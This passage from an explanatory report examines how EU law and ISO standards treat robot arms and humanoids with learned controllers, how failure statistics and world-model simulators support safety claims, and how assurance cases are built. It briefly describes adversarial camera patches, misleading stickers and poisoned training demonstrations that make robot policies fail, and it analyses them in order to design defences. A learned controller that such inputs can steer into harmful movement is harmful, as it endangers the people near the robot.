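The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also includes the rules for working alongside people that used to be in ISO/TS 15066, which is due to become a standard in its own right. ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists further changes, including a force test for one class of robot and cybersecurity requirements where security affects safety. None of the main changes it lists is specific to learned controllers.

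Part 1 excludes household robots, robots in places open to the public, and loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids or molten metal. An annex table matches its clauses to the requirements of the EU's old machinery directive but has no entry for falling or ejected objects, probably because the gripper and its load belong to the application, which Part 2 covers. A company that buys an arm that meets Part 1 therefore still has to deal with dropped parts itself.

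The same annex creates a timing problem, because the European edition of ISO 10218-1 refers to the old directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer that follows a standard listed under an EU law can presume that its product meets the matching legal requirements. ISO 10218-1 will need a new listing before it can give that presumption under the new law.

### Corruption and self-evolving behaviour in the Machinery Regulation

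The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to identify the software and data on which safety depends and protect them against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration. Quarta and colleagues made this kind of change when they halved one gain in an ABB controller. A machine that goes on sale after the regulation applies would have to record it.

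Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* points to EN 50742, a European standard on corruption of machinery, and IEC 62443-4-2, part of a series on the security of industrial control systems, as ways to meet this requirement. *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the certification company Nemko, describes EN 50742 as still in development.

An adversarial patch changes no software, so the corruption rule does not clearly apply to it. A broader rule might apply, because it requires control systems to withstand outside influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazardous situation. The rule does not specify whether a printed pattern in front of a camera counts, but published attacks on real robot arms make it harder for a manufacturer to call such an attack unforeseeable.

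Beyond limits on speed and force, the regulation also requires that no "piece held by the machinery" fall or be ejected, and that an emergency stop create no additional risks. A gripper that drops its load when the power fails would break these rules if the load could hurt someone. But the regulation defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health, so a cracked circuit board that endangers nobody is usually a commercial matter.

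When the European Commission decides which kinds of machine need stricter assessment, the law requires it to consider how severe an injury would be, including how reversible it is. This requirement covers only the part of grade 3 (permanent harm) that concerns people.

Safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" face stricter assessment, in which the manufacturer must involve an outside assessment body. Machines with these functions must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and their manufacturers must keep records of safety-related decisions for a year.

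It is unclear whether a policy that stops learning before it goes on sale is self-evolving. Most AI systems in use have fixed parameters, according to the testing company Intertek (2025), and a narrow reading of the term would exclude them all. Intertek's *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* argues that the test is a system's capability to adapt, so a model with fixed parameters may qualify if its behaviour adapts during use. This is the interpretation of one company, which sells compliance services.

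On either reading, the outside assessment covers only systems that perform safety functions. A manufacturer can avoid this assessment by letting a learned policy move the parts and giving the safety functions to a conventional scanner and controller. The law therefore gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep learned components out of the safety argument.

### How the amended AI Act affects robots

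In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amendment, the act's main high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028, when the high-risk duties for AI in other regulated products start.

Those duties matter here because Article 15 of the AI Act names poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, notes that equally explicit rules for factory robots will depend on what the Commission writes, and adds that the aim is to reorganise the duties, not to remove them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* is more critical, arguing that AI increasingly does the work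 of mechanical safeguards, so an AI failure could kill or seriously injure workers.

Some robot policies will not be high-risk under the amended act. Its definition of a safety component excludes AI used only for automation, convenience or quality control, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A policy that handles knives near people probably meets this definition, but one that handles circuit boards behind a fence probably doesn't. However, a safety component is high-risk only if the product also needs an outside safety assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for learned safety functions but not for learned task programs, so even the knife-handling policy might not be high-risk.

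### Homes have fewer settled rules

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that the EU's electrical or radio-equipment laws cover. A robot vacuum cleaner is an appliance, but it is less clear whether a general-purpose arm or a humanoid counts as one. If it does, general safety requirements still apply, but the Regulation's rules on corruption and self-evolving behaviour do not. The AI Act may not cover these risks either, because a third-party check that concerns only radio interference doesn't make a product high-risk under the Act.

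The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in both homes and factories and, according to Nemko, applies in full from 11 December 2027. It is the most relevant law for faults like the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots, but is less relevant to a misleading sticker on a kitchen cupboard, which exploits no software flaw.

The main safety standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The draft covers personal and commercial service robots and sets requirements for physical contact with people. In North America, UL 3300 covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots.

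Humanoids can also fall over, and cutting the power may make them fall. MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, a proposal for a new standard, explains that existing standards don't cover balancing robots in factories, because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address industrial use. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. By June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* had reached the committee-draft stage. It applies only to industrial settings, so it won't cover a humanoid that unloads a dishwasher at home.

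China is planning mandatory rules for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine national standards, including standards for mechanical safety, electrical safety and ethical design (Zhou and Zhang, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The ethics standard would require a user to confirm intimate physical contact before the robot begins it. The standards have not yet been written, so their technical content is still open.

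| Rule or standard | What it covers | Date or latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1:2025 | Industrial robot arms | In force; European countries must withdraw conflicting standards by March 2027 |
| Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the EU, except many household appliances | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU | Applies in full from 11 December 2027 |
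| AI requirements for machinery | High-risk AI in machinery sold in the EU | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots in homes and businesses | Final draft in June 2026 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industry | Committee draft in June 2026 |

Research has a similar imbalance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concern physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity and standards.

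### What failure-free trials prove

A developer who wants to include a learned policy in the safety argument needs evidence of how often it fails. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
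| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Many tests on real arms use between 10 and 50 trials per condition. Even a robot that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1%. At one part every 19 seconds, it would finish those trials in about an hour and a half, and a 1% failure rate would produce about 15 failures in an eight-hour shift. That rate may be acceptable if the robot only drops screws, but not if it injures people.

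For rare events it is easier to count hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives

T ≈ 3/λ

To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, testers need about three million hours of operation without one. That would take one robot 342 years of continuous operation, or a thousand robots about four months. A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the required total to 4.7 million hours.

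The calculation also assumes that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining the policy produces a different controller, so hours logged with the old one are indirect evidence at best. Likewise, three million hours in tidy kitchens provide little evidence about safety in cluttered ones.

Safety is much easier to demonstrate when the policy is combined with a separate safety function. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous movement less than once per 100 hours, and the safety function fails to stop fewer than one in 10,000 of these movements. The combined rate is then below one per million hours. The developer can show the first limit with 95% confidence by running the policy for 300 hours without a dangerous movement. Showing the second with the same confidence takes 30,000 stops without a failure, which a test rig making one stop every ten seconds would complete in about three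 and a half days. Since each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the confidence that both hold is at least 90%.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of the policy and the safety function is valid only if the safety function is no more likely to fail when the policy fails, so they should not share a camera.

### Why the statistics do not bound an attacker

A measured failure rate is an average over the conditions in the test:

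r = Σ P(c) r(c)

where P(c) is how often condition c occurs and r(c) is the failure rate in that condition. If a condition almost never occurs by chance, it contributes almost nothing to the average, even if the robot always fails in it. An attacker can create that condition on purpose, which makes its P(c) equal to 1.

In the *DRIFT* tests, a patch of random colours did little harm, but an optimised patch of the same size made nearly every task fail. Random patches would almost never match the optimised one, so testing millions of them could still miss the problem. More hours of normal operation would not reveal it either, because the optimised pattern does not occur there.

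The security standard IEC 62443 grades systems by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker they are meant to resist, without estimating how often attacks happen. A similar claim for a robot arm might be that an attacker who can only place objects in the camera's view cannot make the arm exceed its force limit. A separate force limiter could support that claim. Claiming that the same attacker cannot make the arm drop a glass would require either a proof covering every pattern the attacker could show the camera or a search for weaknesses by skilled attackers, which could not prove that none remain.

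Li and colleagues list certified robustness for whole robot trajectories and standardised evaluation among the open problems for VLA models.

### Whether learned simulators can supply the missing hours

Most developers cannot run a policy on real arms for three million hours, so they might run it in a simulator instead. Someone has to model every object in a traditional physics simulator, but a world model learns from recorded video to predict the outcome of an action. Those recordings mostly show successful tasks, so the world model may predict success even when the action should fail.

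Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call this optimism bias. They took actions that would succeed and altered them in six ways that should cause failure: too weak a grip, early release, slipping while carrying, unsteady contact, a tilted wrist and overshooting the object. The starting image stayed the same. They then checked whether the predicted video showed the failure, and define the failure preservation score as

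1 − Pr(the model predicts success | the action should fail)

A perfect simulator would score 100%. The 12 world-model configurations in the test scored between 12.8% and 87.2%. The table gives a selection.

| World model | Input | Completes the task when it should | Preserves failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | Motor commands | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo-GR1, 2 billion | Motor commands | 92.0% | 23.1% |
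| DreamDojo-GR1, 14 billion | Motor commands | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100.0% | 35.9% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96.0% | 56.4% |
| WAN 2.1 | Text | 58.0% | 87.2% |

DreamDojo-GR1 is the small DreamDojo model after further training on recordings from a particular robot. This training made it much better at predicting successful tasks but worse at predicting failures. Larger models were not reliably better.

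The highest-scoring world models are of little use for testing a policy. A policy outputs motor commands, and only a world model that accepts such commands can show what they would do. The six configurations that accept them scored between 12.8% and 48.7%. Yang and colleagues also warn, based on an earlier pilot test, that WAN 2.1 may seem unbiased partly because its videos are too poor to show a recognisable success.

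These scores weaken any statistical claim from simulated runs. If a simulator shows only a share f of real failures, n simulated runs without a failure support only

p ≈ 3 / (n f)

With 300 runs, the highest plausible failure rate is about 2% for the best model that accepts motor commands and almost 8% for the worst, compared with 1% on a real arm. Even these model figures are optimistic, because they assume that the policy's failures are as easy to predict as those in the benchmark. More simulated runs would lower the calculated rates, but they can't reveal a kind of failure that the simulator never produces.

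The individual scores are also rough. Most are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 tests per model, so one test would change a score by 2.6 points. A vision-language model judged the videos and agreed with human experts in just over 85% of cases. These errors are too small to account for the gap between 48.7% and 100%. The benchmark covers only short tabletop tasks and doesn't include attacks on a policy.

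A world model can still help developers look for failures, since they can check each predicted failure on a real arm. It cannot yet support a claim that failures are rare. The same bias could affect a latent safety filter, which also relies on a world model.

### An assurance case for one policy in two places

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a widely used method for making this case for learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published it in 2021. It has six stages, each with its own claims and evidence.

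Suppose a company trains one pick-and-place policy for two uses. In a factory, an arm inside a safety fence moves circuit boards from a tray to a fixture. In a home, an arm on a wheeled base clears the dinner table.

| AMLAS stage | Factory | Home | Where evidence is lacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define what safety depends on | The fence protects people; the policy must not crack boards unnoticed | The policy must not scald, cut or strike anyone | Home: nobody can list every object and situation |
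| Set requirements for the model | A limit on cracked boards | A limit for each kind of injury | Home: no agreed measure of safe knife handling |
| Justify the training data | Demonstrations with the actual boards and lighting | Demonstrations from many homes, including mistakes | Both: no reliable test for poisoned demonstrations |
| Justify the training | Records of each design choice and result | The same | Both: low training error is weak evidence of safe motion |
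| Verify the model | Trials on the real arm | Trials in many homes | Both: attacks. Home: rare injuries |
| Justify its use in the whole system | Inspection after the arm, and a rule for stopping it | Force limits, a runtime monitor and a safety filter | Home: proof that the monitor and filter work under attack |

The factory case can be fairly strong. Suppose the company wants fewer than one board in 10,000 to leave the cell cracked and unnoticed. If it relied on the policy alone, the arm would have to move 30,000 boards without cracking any, which takes about 20 shifts. If it adds an electrical test after the arm, it needs to show only that the policy cracks fewer than one board in 100 and that the test misses fewer than one cracked board in 100. It can do this with 300 boards that the arm moves without damage and 300 deliberately cracked boards that the test catches.

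The electrical test doesn't use the policy's camera, so an altered image can't affect it. If an attack made the arm crack every board, about 1% of them, or 15 in a shift, could still pass the test. If a rule stopped the arm after ten rejected boards in a row, only about one cracked board would pass for every ten such attacks. The test offers no protection against damage it can't detect, like the internal defect in the drone propeller. The 300 cracked boards have to include the kinds of damage an attack would cause, and nobody can be sure that they include them all.

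The technicians' safety depends on the fence and its gate switch, so the safety argument requires no claim about the policy. It must still show that an intruder who controls the computer cannot disable the gate switch.

The safety case for homes is much weaker. A low force limit and rounded surfaces reduce the harm from a collision, but they don't prevent scalds from spilled tea. Suppose the arm encounters one hot cup per hour of operation, and the company wants less than one scald per million hours. If lifting a hot cup always caused a scald, a learned recogniser would have to miss fewer than one hot cup in a million, and the company would have to test it on three million hot cups without a miss. Most lifts would end safely, so the company could test fewer cups, but it would then need evidence of how often lifting a hot cup causes a scald.

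A temperature sensor in the fingers is a better solution. It can stop the arm from lifting anything hot, engineers can verify it separately, and a "cold" sticker on the cup doesn't affect it. But an insulated mug stays cool on the outside, so the company would have to add another sensor or exclude such mugs from the stated use.

No equally simple sensor can distinguish a knife from a spoon. The company could tell owners to put knives away first, but the Machinery Regulation, where it applies, requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and people will certainly forget. The company could instead rely on a learned recogniser whose reliability nobody has established, or design a gripper that cannot hold cutlery. On present evidence, only this gripper supports a strong safety claim, but it makes the robot less useful.

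### Certifying a learned controller or containing it

Some engineers would base the safety claim on simple safety functions, such as a force limiter, and give the learned policy no part in it. These functions are far easier to verify than a policy, and the developer can retrain the policy without repeating the safety tests. This approach also works against attackers as long as they cannot reach the safety functions. A force limiter holds the force down whether a worn joint, an adversarial patch or a poisoned demonstration caused the movement.

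One argument for certifying learned components is that containment does not address every hazard. Whether a movement is dangerous may depend on whether the object is a carrot or a finger, and a limit on speed or force applies equally to both. The Machinery Regulation provides a route for assessing learned safety functions, and EUROGIP gives vision systems that detect people as one example. Another argument is that cars, aircraft and medicines also go on sale without proof that they will never cause harm, so it would be unreasonable to demand that proof only of robots. A large fleet could eventually collect enough operating hours to support a claim that accidental failures are rare.

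A narrow recogniser is much easier to certify than a whole policy. It detects one condition, such as a hand near the blade, and developers can test it on millions of stored images without moving a robot arm. A policy's actions change what it observes next, so recorded images cannot replace trials. The recogniser's test results also remain valid when the policy changes, as long as the recogniser stays fixed and the new policy doesn't move the camera into unfamiliar positions.

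Attacks remain the main difficulty for this approach. The stickers that made a household robot misidentify objects worked on a recogniser, not on a motion policy, so a high score on ordinary images would not have revealed the weakness. A depth or heat sensor that does not rely on the same image would help detect a hand but might not identify a knife. For now, a manufacturer can make a sound safety case for an arm with a learned controller where the dangerous quantity is a distance, a force or a temperature. Where the danger depends on recognising an object, the manufacturer has to restrict what the arm can pick up or keep people out of its reach.
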